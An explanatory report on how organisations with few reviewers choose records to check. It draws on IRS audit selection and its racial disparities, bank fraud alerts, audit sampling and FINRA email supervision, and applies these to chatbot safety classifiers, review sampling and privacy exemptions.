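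By the first estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. By the second, the gap was 1.34 points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited.

### Which audits caused the gap

| Taxpayers | Overall audit rate | Estimated gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.53% | 0.81–1.34 |
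| EITC claimants | 1.44% | 1.95–2.89 |
| Everyone else | 0.31% | 0.10–0.18 |

In Elzayn and colleagues' main calculation, 70–73% of the gap comes from unequal audit rates between Black and other EITC claimants, although other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. Only about a fifth arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants more often.

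Nearly all of the gap came from audits by mail. These are cheap for the IRS but can be hard on poor families, who may struggle to find the right documents. The IRS did about two-thirds of its audits of EITC claimants before paying the refund, and people who don't reply usually lose the money they claimed.

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, found a related spike in audit rates among people with very low incomes. Projects checking EITC eligibility explained at least half of it.

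### How the goal of the audits changed who was selected

Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so differences in underreporting don't fully explain the gap. They then used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other selection rules, keeping the share of EITC claimants audited at about 1.45%.

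| What the simulated rule looked for | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, for comparison | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

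The gap reverses when audits target all underreported tax instead of overclaimed credits. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, and these errors lead to overclaimed credits. The largest amounts of underreported tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the EITC, and these people were disproportionately non-Black.

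The choice of goal explains only part of the gap. A rule based on the true overclaims would produce a gap of 1.08 points, while the predictive model produced one of 1.75. The model's errors therefore seem to have exaggerated a real difference between the groups. Missing data may be one reason, since the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity (2024) noted that the IRS is more likely to lack data for Black taxpayers, especially unmarried parents.

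Changing the goal would make the same number of audits cost about ten times as much. An EITC audit involving substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC audits, and nearly all of the selected returns would be of the more expensive kind. The IRS would also detect far more unpaid tax, and the extra tax would exceed the extra cost.

A chatbot company faces a similar choice when it decides what its classifier should look for. If it ranks chats by the probability of any rule violation, reviewers may mostly see swearing and sexual role-play. Ranking by the risk of serious injury would show them different chats from different users. Removing data on race or age from the classifier would not make that choice neutral.

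### The IRS response up to 2026

After the first version of the study appeared in 2023, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to Congress that the agency was "deeply concerned". That September, the IRS (2023) reported that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings and that it had started to change how it selected EITC returns for audit.

The IRS started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots, one of which selects EITC claimants by their business expenses. But it had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap.

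A goal of reducing the gap would have to specify whether it means the difference between the audit rates or their ratio. If the IRS halved EITC audits for every group, the rates in the first row of the table would fall to 1.50% and 0.52%. The difference would shrink from 1.96 points to 0.98, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

Progress has probably slowed since then. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, made six recommendations on fairer selection, and all six were still open in January 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reported that the Trump administration put the staff of the Treasury's Equity Hub on leave that month, likely stalling efforts to fix the bias. The IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, according to GAO's *Artificial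 Intelligence* (2026).

The IRS had also planned to shift its focus to high-end tax evasion, but audits of partnerships fell 76% between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). The agency started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, after losing 27% of its examination and collection staff (The Fiscal Times, *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts*, 2026).

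Pressure to check credit claims may grow again. The IRS paid 26.5% of refundable credits improperly in 2025, up from 21.9% in 2024 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). The agency has fewer staff, so cheap audits by mail are an easy response, and those audits caused most of the gap.

### Raising revenue and measuring non-compliance with the same audits

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure non-compliance. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, starts with a model that predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. The IRS could audit a few of the highest-scoring returns outright. For the rest, the method converts each prediction *r* into a weight:

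*ρ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*r* − *κ*))).

Here *κ* is the prediction for the lowest-ranked return that the IRS could still audit within its budget if it took the highest scores first. A small *α* gives all returns similar weights, while a large one favours the riskiest. The method then groups returns with similar weights into strata, picks a stratum with probability proportional to its average weight, and draws a return from it at random. Because every return has a known chance of selection, inverse-probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers.

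The researchers tested this on research audits from 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the whole population. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found less than $200 |
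|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower-spread version | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found 3.2 times as much unpaid tax as random selection. Its estimates had almost no bias but varied 1.7 times as much. The second and third methods used the model to estimate non-compliance among unaudited taxpayers, which made their estimates less variable but biased.

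When bias and spread are combined, the third method has the smallest typical error, about 10%, compared with about 25% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. An agency that can tolerate some bias might reasonably prefer it, but in practice the agency would not know how large the bias was, and repeating the audits would not average it away. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates unacceptable for many public uses if they have no guarantee against bias.

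The more effective methods also tended to select people with higher incomes, which fits Elzayn and colleagues' results. These figures wouldn't carry over to chats, because nearly half of the randomly selected returns had at least $200 in unpaid tax, while 600 random chats with a harm rate of 0.1% would probably include at most one harmful chat.

### Two groups of chats with different false alarm rates

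Suppose a company has a million chats, half from group A and half from group B, which might differ in language, dialect or age. In both groups, 0.1% of chats are harmful and the classifier flags 80% of those. But it also wrongly flags 2% of harmless chats in group A and 4% in group B, perhaps because it misclassifies some of group B's slang.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 500,000 | 500,000 |
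| Harmful chats flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Harmless chats flagged | 9,990 | 19,980 |
| Share of all chats flagged | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Precision | 3.85% | 1.96% |

The classifier flags group B almost twice as often as group A, although group B's chats are no more harmful. If reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 flagged chats, about 662 will come from group B and 338 from group A. They will find about 13 harmful chats in each group, but they will also read about 649 harmless chats from group B and 325 from group A.

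Group A is also worse off. The extra false alarms take up reviewers' time, so reviewers find only 26 harmful chats in total, compared with 38 if the false alarm rate were 2% for everyone.

### How retraining can widen the gap

Accurate reviewers could help close this gap. They would dismiss 98% of the flags in group B, and a classifier trained on those decisions could learn that the slang is usually harmless. The danger comes from reviewers' mistakes and from careless use of their decisions.

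Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm as harmful 5% of the harmless chats they read from each group. They will mark about 29 chats from group A as harmful and 45 from group B. If the company retrains its classifier with these chats as examples of harm and unflagged chats as examples of harmless conversation, 61% of the harmful examples will come from group B. If reviewers also misunderstand the slang and wrongly confirm 10% of group B's harmless chats, 78 of the harmful examples will come from group B and 29 from group A. The new classifier will probably flag group B even more often, which will give reviewers more chances to repeat the mistake.

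The IRS division that audits credit claims has a similar problem in its records. GAO found that the division counted an audit as leading to a change if the taxpayer didn't respond or sent too little information. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond. Because the division uses past results to plan new audits, GAO warned that it could select the kinds of returns whose filers don't answer letters, whether or not those returns are wrong.

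A chatbot company would make the same error if it assumed that every unappealed ban was correct, because people who find it hard to write an appeal may be less likely to try.

The IRS avoids part of this problem by training the Discriminant Function only on random audits. A chatbot company would struggle to do the same, because 15,000 random chats would include only about 15 harmful ones. It could still train on both the flags reviewers confirmed and those they dismissed, and have a second person check confirmed chats without seeing the score.

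### What is known about chat classifiers

Nobody outside the companies can tell how large these gaps are in practice, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their review systems don't give false alarm rates by users' dialect, age or mental health. The closest evidence comes from Yue and Vance's tests, in which Claude Haiku tended to wrongly flag news comments that often used the word "you". People who write this way could trigger more false alarms, although the bias didn't appear in the chatbot dialogues they tested.

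The evidence on language is also indirect. Clio sorted ordinary topics about equally well in 15 languages, but correctly sorting a chat about cooking is much easier than recognising a veiled threat. The evidence on age is weaker still, because both of OpenAI's studies of emotional use left out people who reported being under 18. A teenager who jokes about dying of embarrassment could plausibly trigger more false alarms than an adult who writes more formally.

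Mental health is the hardest case, because a self-harm classifier is supposed to detect distress. People with depression may have more chats that deserve a flag, so a higher flag rate wouldn't prove bias. The company would have to compare how often the classifier flags harmless chats from people with and without depression. Someone describing how they recovered from suicidal thoughts might trigger many false alarms, and a stranger would then read some of the most private chats the company holds.

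### Separate thresholds

The company could raise the score threshold for group B until its false alarm rate is also 2%. If this lowered recall in that group from 80% to 70%, the classifier would miss 50 more harmful chats but flag 9,990 fewer harmless ones. If reviewers could read only 1,000 flagged chats, they would find about 36 harmful ones instead of 26, including 17 from group B instead of 13. But if they could read every flagged chat, the higher threshold would only make them miss more people in group B who needed help.

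Separate thresholds also require the company to know each user's group whenever it scores a chat. Software can easily recognise a user's language from the text. For race or mental health, the company would have to infer a sensitive trait for every user, and treating people differently because of that trait could break discrimination laws. Training the classifier on more harmless chats from group B would be better if it works, since the company would need group labels only while building and testing the classifier.

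Even with equal error rates, a classifier's precision could differ between groups. If 0.2% of chats in one group were harmful and 0.1% in another, a classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false alarm rate in both would have a precision of 7.4% in the first and 3.85% in the second. The company has to decide which kind of equality it wants. IRS officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of non-compliance should face similar audit risk, whatever their demographic group. For chats, this would mean that equally harmful or equally harmless chats should have the same chance of review, whatever the user's group.

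### Checking error rates in each group

Measuring false alarm rates takes little reading. The company already knows what share of each group's chats it flags, and most flags are false alarms, so reviewers only need a rough estimate of precision, the share of flagged chats that are harmful. Suppose they read 200 random flagged chats from each group and find eight harmful ones in group A and four in group B. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is then about 1.9% to 2.0% in group A and 3.9% to 4.1% in group B. Reading all 400 chats would take one person about 33 hours.

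Comparing recall is much harder. Each group has 100 missed harmful chats among roughly 480,000 to 490,000 unflagged ones. If reviewers read 1,000 at random from one group and found nothing, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be more than 1,400 missed chats, nearly three times the group's total number of harmful chats. A company could therefore show that it has fixed unequal false alarms long before it could show that it protects both groups equally well.

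All of these checks require some information about who belongs to each group. The most direct way to get it is to ask users, but they may not answer. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*, Daniel Ho, one of Elzayn's co-authors, said that response rates had fallen sharply at some agencies that made it voluntary to provide race data. People who do answer may also differ from those who don't.

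Elzayn and colleagues inferred race from names and addresses, so they did not need to ask taxpayers. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) used another method to estimate racial disparities in tax deductions for mortgage interest. Such methods can measure a gap between large groups without establishing any one person's race. But a chatbot company may not know a free user's real name or address, and guessing mental health from chats would create a new sensitive record about each user.

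The tax study offers a way to limit that risk. Treasury economists handled the steps that required taxpayers' identities and gave the other researchers only anonymised data. A chatbot company could similarly have a separate team hold the group data, keep it away from reviewers, and report only error rates for large groups. The company could start with language, which it can identify from the chats, and with the ages that users have already given.

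## Limited reviewers elsewhere: card fraud, company accounts and brokers' messages

Banks, auditors and brokerage firms also have far more records than their staff can check. They have been choosing what to review for much longer than chatbot companies have, but each has an advantage that chatbot companies lack. A bank usually hears from the customer when it misses a fraud, an auditor knows how much each invoice is worth, and brokers know that their firm reads their messages.

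### How banks choose which card payments to check

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on the one their industrial partner used. Automatic rules block clearly fraudulent payments. Hand-written rules and a classifier then score the payments that went through, and investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious ones. If the cardholder confirms a fraud, the bank blocks the card, and investigators typically check its other recent payments.

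Investigators have time for only a few calls, so the researchers assume that investigators receive the *k* highest-ranked alerts each day. Precision among the top *k* is the share of those alerts that are fraud. The researchers prefer to count cards instead of payments, because one call covers all of a card's recent payments. In their example, investigators check 100 cards and find fraud on 40, so precision is 40%. Only 50 cards had fraud that day, so even a perfect ranking could have reached only 50%. The researchers therefore also divide precision by that maximum, which gives 80%.

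Precision among the top *k* measures only the part of the ranking that investigators see. A classifier could get much better at ordering millions of ordinary payments without changing the top 100. A chatbot company could use the same measure for the accounts in its review queue, but it could not calculate an equivalent of the 80%, because it never learns how many harmful accounts it had that day.

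### Late and missing labels

A bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent in several ways, and the fastest one covers the fewest payments.

| How the bank gets the label | When | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator phones the cardholder | Soon after the alert | Covers only the most suspicious payments |
| The cardholder disputes the payment | Often days or weeks later | Depends on the cardholder noticing |
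| Nobody disputes the payment | After a set period, such as a month | Counts unnoticed frauds as genuine |

Fraudsters keep changing their methods, so a bank has good reason to train its classifier on the fast labels. But those labels come only from the payments that the previous classifier scored as most suspicious. A new classifier trained on them alone learns to separate frauds from genuine payments that look like frauds, but learns little about ordinary payments. If the previous classifier ranked a new kind of fraud low, the new one has no examples of it.

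Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested this on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. In the main experiments, investigators checked 100 cards a day and the remaining labels arrived a week later. The researchers trained one classifier only on the investigators' labels, another only on the late labels, and a third on both together. Their own method averaged the scores of the first two.

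The averaged scores put more frauds among the top alerts than the mixed classifier did. The classifier trained only on checked alerts also beat the mixed one at the top of the ranking, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments. So a company can use checked alerts to choose which suspicious cases to check next, but it shouldn't use a classifier trained only on those alerts to judge the rest of its traffic.

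The researchers also tried to correct the bias with inverse-probability weighting, but this made the alerts less precise. The payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be selected, so the weighting reduced the influence of the most important examples. The weighting worked in a test where selection depended only on the size of the payment.

Checking random payments would give the classifier more representative examples, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider it unrealistic. They argue that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, since every such check leaves a riskier payment unchecked. This is also a serious practical objection to reviewing random chats.

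The objection is stronger for a bank than for a chatbot company, because cardholders eventually report many of the frauds that a bank misses, while few people report a harmful chat. If a company treated every unflagged and unreported chat as harmless after a month, the 200 missed chats in the million-conversation example would be labeled harmless in its training data. They would make up only 0.02% of the examples with that label, but they are a fifth of all the harmful chats, so the company would be training its classifier to keep missing them.

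### Random checks on automatically approved payments

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, makes random checks a condition of letting software approve payments alone. The bank checks a random share of payments and waits for labels showing which were fraudulent. It then calculates an upper limit on the share of fraud among low-scoring payments. Software can approve those payments if the limit is below the bank's tolerance; otherwise, analysts keep reviewing them.

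Deng simulated these checks on public datasets. In one example with online payments, 6,643 checked payments with low scores included 85 frauds, or 1.28%. The upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.91%, just under the 2% tolerance, so the software could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Analysts reviewed the other 490 and a random sample of 308 approved payments. The approved payments turned out to include 41 frauds, or 1.48%.

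The checks save work by justifying more automation, but they also take up analysts' time. In the same dataset, with labels arriving after three days, a 10% rate required the least reviewing:

| Chance of a random check | Share of all payments that analysts reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At 5%, the bank had too little evidence to approve as many payments automatically. At 20% and above, the extra checks took more time than they saved.

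Deng also proves that past checks can't guarantee anything about current payments unless the bank assumes a limit on how fast fraud changes. When Deng set that limit at a daily rise in the fraud rate of 2.5% of the bank's tolerance, the share of online payments that software could handle alone fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. A chatbot company should be at least as cautious, since one model update can change the chatbot's replies overnight, making last month's random sample out of date.

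The check rates used in these fields don't suit chatbot transcripts. Reading 5% of a million chats would take 50,000 reviews, and a 2% tolerance would be meaningless when only 0.1% of chats are harmful.

Making each case quicker would also relieve investigators. *FAA Framework* (2025) proposes using language models to help investigate card-fraud alerts, which mainly involves gathering evidence. If this halved the time per case, the same staff could check twice as many alerts. For chats, a model could similarly gather an account's flagged messages, but the reviewer would then depend on the model's selection.

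A study of money laundering shows how easily such models can look better than they are. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) kept all 1,251 illicit transactions from a synthetic test set of about a million, but only 2,502 legitimate ones. On this smaller set, seven open-weight language models had a precision of 32–34%, while flagging every transaction would score 33.3%. When the results are weighted to represent the full million, flagging everything has a precision of 0.123%, and the models' precision was barely different. The prompts didn't say clearly which transaction to judge, so the models might do better with clearer prompts. But a safety team that tests a model on a set rich in harmful chats should also compare it with flagging every chat.

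### Monetary-unit sampling in company accounts

An auditor checking a company's invoices wants to know whether the total is wrong by enough to mislead investors. A large invoice can distort the total more than a small one, so auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, in which an invoice's chance of selection grows with its value.

Suppose the invoices total $10 million and the auditor wants 100 selections, or one for every $100,000. The auditor lists the invoices with a running total, picks a random dollar within the first $100,000, and then selects every 100,000th dollar after it. The auditor checks each invoice that contains a selected dollar. An invoice for $1,000 has a 1% chance of being checked, one for $25,000 has a 25% chance, and any invoice of at least $100,000 is certain to be checked.

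If the $10 million consists of 20 invoices for $200,000 each and 6,000 for $1,000 each, every large invoice contains two selected dollars. The auditor therefore checks all 20 large invoices and 60 small ones, which together cover $4.06 million. If the auditor instead gave every invoice an equal chance and drew 80, they would cover about $133,000 on average, and most such samples would include no large invoice.

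International Standard on Auditing 530 and its US counterpart for listed companies, AS 2315, let auditors choose between statistical sampling and samples based on judgment, and neither sets a fixed sample size. Both require the auditor to give every item in the population a chance of selection and to use the errors found in the sample to estimate the error in the whole population. Under the international standard, an auditor may treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, and needs a high degree of certainty that it isn't representative of the population.

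Suppose the auditor in the first example finds two overstated invoices:

| Recorded amount | Correct amount | Overstatement | Chance of selection | Projected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $300,000 | $294,000 | $6,000 | 100% | $6,000 |

The auditor divides each overstatement by the invoice's chance of selection, which gives a projected error of $31,000. The auditor also needs a 95% upper limit on the total error. With no errors in the sample, that limit would be about three intervals, or $300,000, which is the rule of three applied to dollars. With these two errors, it is about $350,000. The invoices pass if the auditor can tolerate a total error of $400,000, but with a tolerance of $200,000 the auditor has to do more work, even though the projected error is far lower.

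Sampling chats by classifier score works in much the same way, with scores in place of dollar amounts. However, an invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded amount, so the auditor knows the most that an unchecked invoice could add to the error. A chat's score is only a guess and doesn't limit how harmful the chat could be.

Monetary-unit sampling is also bad at finding understated amounts. A bill recorded as $1,000 that should be $100,000 has only a 1% chance of selection, and a bill missing from the records has none. Auditors look for missing bills in other ways, such as examining payments made after year-end. A dangerous chat with a low score poses a similar problem, but a chatbot company has no later payments to examine.

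Auditors also have a different purpose from a team looking for people in danger. They can accept many small errors because these barely affect the total, but the team can't dismiss a case just because it is rare.

### What US rules require for brokers' messages

Of the three fields, reviewing brokers' messages is the most like reviewing chats, because the records are text and most of them are innocent. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. Until 1998, its predecessors required firms to review all their brokers' correspondence about securities transactions. They dropped that requirement because the growth of email made it impractical.

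FINRA's current supervision rule, *3110. Supervision*, took effect in December 2014. It requires firms to have written procedures for reviewing emails and other written messages about their securities business. The procedures must suit the firm's size, structure and customers, and must identify customer complaints, instructions, and messages on certain regulated subjects. The firm can decide how many other messages to review according to risk. A qualified supervisor is responsible for the reviews and must record who read what, when, and what the firm did about any significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review".

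In its guidance, *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007), FINRA says a firm can choose messages for review by searching for suspicious words, reading a random percentage, or combining the two. FINRA sets no minimum percentage but expects the amount to be reasonable. It suggests reading a larger share of messages from someone with a disciplinary record, and adding a random sample if the firm lacks confidence in its word list.

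Firms should keep the list confidential, test it regularly, and include industry jargon. They should exclude standard disclaimers from the search, since a phrase such as "does not guarantee" would otherwise flag every email that contains it. They must also be able to review messages in every language they use to do business with the public.

Using software doesn't excuse a firm for a bad word list. Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014) quotes FINRA as holding each supervisor responsible for any deficiency in the search criteria that makes the system unreasonable.

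### An inadequate sample: the Wilson-Davis case

In 2013, the president of Wilson-Davis, a Utah brokerage firm with about 36 brokers, alternated weekly between reading 100 emails that the firm's email vendor had picked at random and reading emails that contained any of 24 search terms. FINRA found both methods inadequate and fined the firm $32,500 (FINRA, 2019). The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

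BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth* (2019) quotes the settlement, in which FINRA objected that the random sample was too small a part of the firm's email and was drawn without regard to which people and offices had sent the messages. Most search terms flagged very few emails. Two terms produced the vast majority of flags, and at least one of those raised too many false alarms. The firm had not based the list of terms on its own risks, and it didn't evaluate or change the list during the eight months in question.

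In the same article, blog author Bill Singer objects that FINRA never said how many emails the firm should have read, or how many improper ones it missed. The first complaint is fair, since a firm can't easily meet a "reasonable" standard without a number. But the sample was clearly weak. It averaged about 1.4 emails per broker per week, and if one email in 1,000 was improper, a random sample of 100 would contain no improper emails about 90% of the time. As for the second complaint, the firm's own reviews could hardly have shown how many improper emails it missed.

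Other firms chose even worse search terms. Vigilant (2024), a compliance company, describes a firm that used its own name as a keyword, although the name appeared in almost every email. Another firm searched more than 220,000 customer survey responses using a list of terms built for another purpose. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Censures Firm for Unreported Call-Center Complaints*, the firm reported 2,423 complaints and failed to report more than 1,600 others. It therefore reported at most about 60% of the complaints. Outsiders can rarely estimate how much a selection method missed, as they can from these figures.

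Some messages never had a chance of being selected for review. Hedge Fund Law Report's *FINRA Sanctions Firm for Lax Onboarding and Email Review Practices* describes a firm that allegedly left about 3.5 million emails unmonitored over nine years, mainly because it didn't promptly add new employees to its monitoring system. FINRA (2025) fined another firm, Investment Placement Group, $100,000 for failures that included not properly supervising a messaging platform it had approved. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by adding a voice mode or a new app without connecting it to the review queue.

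### When reviewers approve everything

Selecting the right messages for review doesn't help if reviewers wrongly clear them. One broker at Great Point Capital sent customers more than a thousand misleading emails about investments. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*, which doesn't name the firm, reports that the firm's software flagged 130 of them and that staff marked all 130 as compliant. FINRA (2026) fined Great Point $250,000 in total, partly for separate failures in monitoring trades. The firm acted against the broker only after a regulator's request led it to investigate.

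The software missed most of the emails, but this hardly mattered, because one properly read email could have exposed the broker. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, a more sensitive filter would not have solved the problem, but a second reader could have. A random 5% sample of the flags that staff dismissed would have had about a 99.9% chance of including at least one of the 130. A chatbot company could easily reread a sample of its own dismissed flags, which would also show how often its reviewers miss real harm.

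The second reader has to be independent. At another firm, MCAP, some supervisors reviewed their own messages, and FINRA found that thousands of messages went without reasonable review over about seven years.

### What carries over from brokers to chatbot users

Chatbot companies could easily adopt much of FINRA's approach, including written criteria, a record of each decision, regular tests of the filter, and named people who answer for its failures. FINRA's public settlements also let other firms learn what went wrong.

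The monitoring itself is harder to copy for chatbots. Brokers write at work, their firm trains them in the rules, and they know that a supervisor may read their messages. This probably deters some misconduct, although it may also push brokers towards private phones and apps. Chatbot users often write about their private lives and may not expect a person to read their messages, and some would stop asking for help if they did.

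Brokerage firms can also sample messages from every employee. Wilson-Davis, for example, had only about 36 brokers. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, and at five minutes per chat, reading one chat a year from each user would take about 36,000 full-time reviewers.

### Why a random share is hard to evade

Anyone who learns a fixed selection rule can avoid review with certainty. FINRA warns in its guidance that a broker can get around a word list by not using the words on it. If a firm also reads some messages at random, no wording guarantees that a message will escape review, because the writer can't predict or influence which messages are picked.

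A bookkeeper who knows that auditors check every invoice of at least $100,000 can avoid that check by keeping each fake one at $9,000. With monetary-unit sampling, each fake still has a 9% chance of selection. If ten fakes are scattered through the list, the auditor has roughly a 61% chance of checking at least one. International auditing standards on fraud also require auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable, for example by varying what they test and when.

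Random review works best against people who send many bad messages. If a firm reads a random 1% of emails, a broker who sends 200 misleading ones has an 87% chance of having at least one read. If a chatbot company reads a random 100 of a million chats, or one in 10,000, a user with 50 harmful chats has only a 0.5% chance of having at least one read, which would hardly deter anyone.

For a chatbot company, the random share is more useful for finding widely used tricks than rare ones. Suppose 500 chats in a million use the same disguise, and the classifier misses all of them. The company would have to read about 6,000 random chats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which would take more than a year at 100 a week.

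It could find the disguise sooner by reading more of the chats just below the threshold, but only if the disguised chats scored that high.

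## Privacy: Azure's review exemptions and the ChatGPT logs produced in court

A random sample can reveal missed harm only in chats the company is allowed to read. Some business customers have agreements that bar the AI company's staff from reading their chats. Microsoft describes how this works on Azure, its cloud service, which hosts models from OpenAI and other developers for companies to use in their own software.

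### How Azure selects prompts for review

Classifiers check customers' prompts and the models' replies for several kinds of harm and rate its severity. According to Microsoft, other software then measures how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. If the pattern suggests abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of that customer's prompts and replies for review. Software reviews the sample by default, often with a language model, and staff review it further where necessary.

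Azure's customer is usually a business rather than the person typing. A hospital whose chatbot serves thousands of patients may count as one customer, so one patient's dangerous chat might barely change the hospital's overall pattern of use.

Microsoft's reviewers are company employees, and they may open only prompts and replies that the system has flagged or that form part of a potentially abusive pattern. Once a team manager has approved their access, they retrieve individual requests by ID number on secured workstations. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there.

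These limits protect privacy well, but they leave no room for a random share, even among customers with no exemption.

Microsoft's current privacy page doesn't specify how long the company keeps prompts for human review. An earlier version gave a 30-day limit, as a user noted in a question on Microsoft's forum (Simon 2025, in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). Another customer, Frenel, asked how to stop the storage because it conflicted with her company's security policy. A volunteer moderator replied in March 2026 that the 30-day period still applied. This is probably right, but it isn't a commitment from Microsoft.

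### Customers with no chance of selection

Customers can apply for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring if they handle highly sensitive data, don't want Microsoft to store and read their prompts, or have no right to allow it. They must meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria, which may be stricter for some advanced models.

For approved customers, Microsoft stores no prompts for abuse monitoring and does no human review. Software may still check each prompt and reply as it passes through. If the software detects signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

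Suppose exempt customers hold 200,000 of the million conversations in the earlier example, and 0.1% of the other 800,000 are harmful. Reviewers could sample those 800,000 and estimate that about 800 are harmful. The exempt chats might contain no harmful conversations, or 200 if they are harmful equally often, or 1,000 if they are harmful five times as often. The sample would look the same in each case, and weighting can't correct for this because the exempt chats never enter the sample.

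Automated flags offer a partial substitute. If the classifier flagged 2.08% of the exempt chats, as in the original example, it would produce about 4,160 flags. At the usual precision of 3.85%, about 160 would be correct. But exempt customers may well include hospitals and law firms, whose ordinary work involves self-harm and violence. Their flags could be wrong far more often, and nobody at Microsoft could read the chats to check.

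### Zero-retention contracts

OpenAI offers some business customers stronger privacy terms. It deletes their prompts and replies once it has processed a request, and its staff can't review them, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). However, OpenAI may keep images flagged as possible child abuse material for manual review, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*.

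The existing safety checks for these customers cover one interaction at a time, so they can miss someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI is testing a system to find such patterns, Private Safety Processing. The system processes data that stays on the customer's infrastructure or that OpenAI stores encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal, without the underlying text (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)).

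Anthropic initially required business customers using two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes Anthropic's prediction that this would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic considered the requirement essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. It has since made plans to relax the rule by letting these customers keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

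OpenAI's new system may detect more abuse, but reviewers can't check its signals without transcripts. The customer's own staff could read a random sample of chats and report only how many were harmful. The AI company would then have to trust a customer that might be reporting its own misuse.

### How 20 million ChatGPT conversations became evidence

The largest known sample of ChatGPT conversations to leave OpenAI's sole control came from copyright lawsuits, not safety review. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, so they asked for its conversation logs as evidence.

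OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had compressed its old logs and could not search them without decompressing billions of conversations. In May 2025, the publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's number. In August, the publishers gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, chosen from metadata such as dates.

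OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) calls this a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. Both accounts can be true if the publishers picked at random from the list. The sample excluded software developers and ChatGPT's business and education customers, so it could not represent all of OpenAI's traffic.

The two sides then disagreed over who would see the unrelated chats. OpenAI wanted to search the sample for the publishers' content and hand over only the matches. It cited the publishers' estimate that 0.001–0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. It also cited *Nichols v. Noom*, in which a judge on the same court ordered search terms to be applied first to chats with an automated weight-loss coach.

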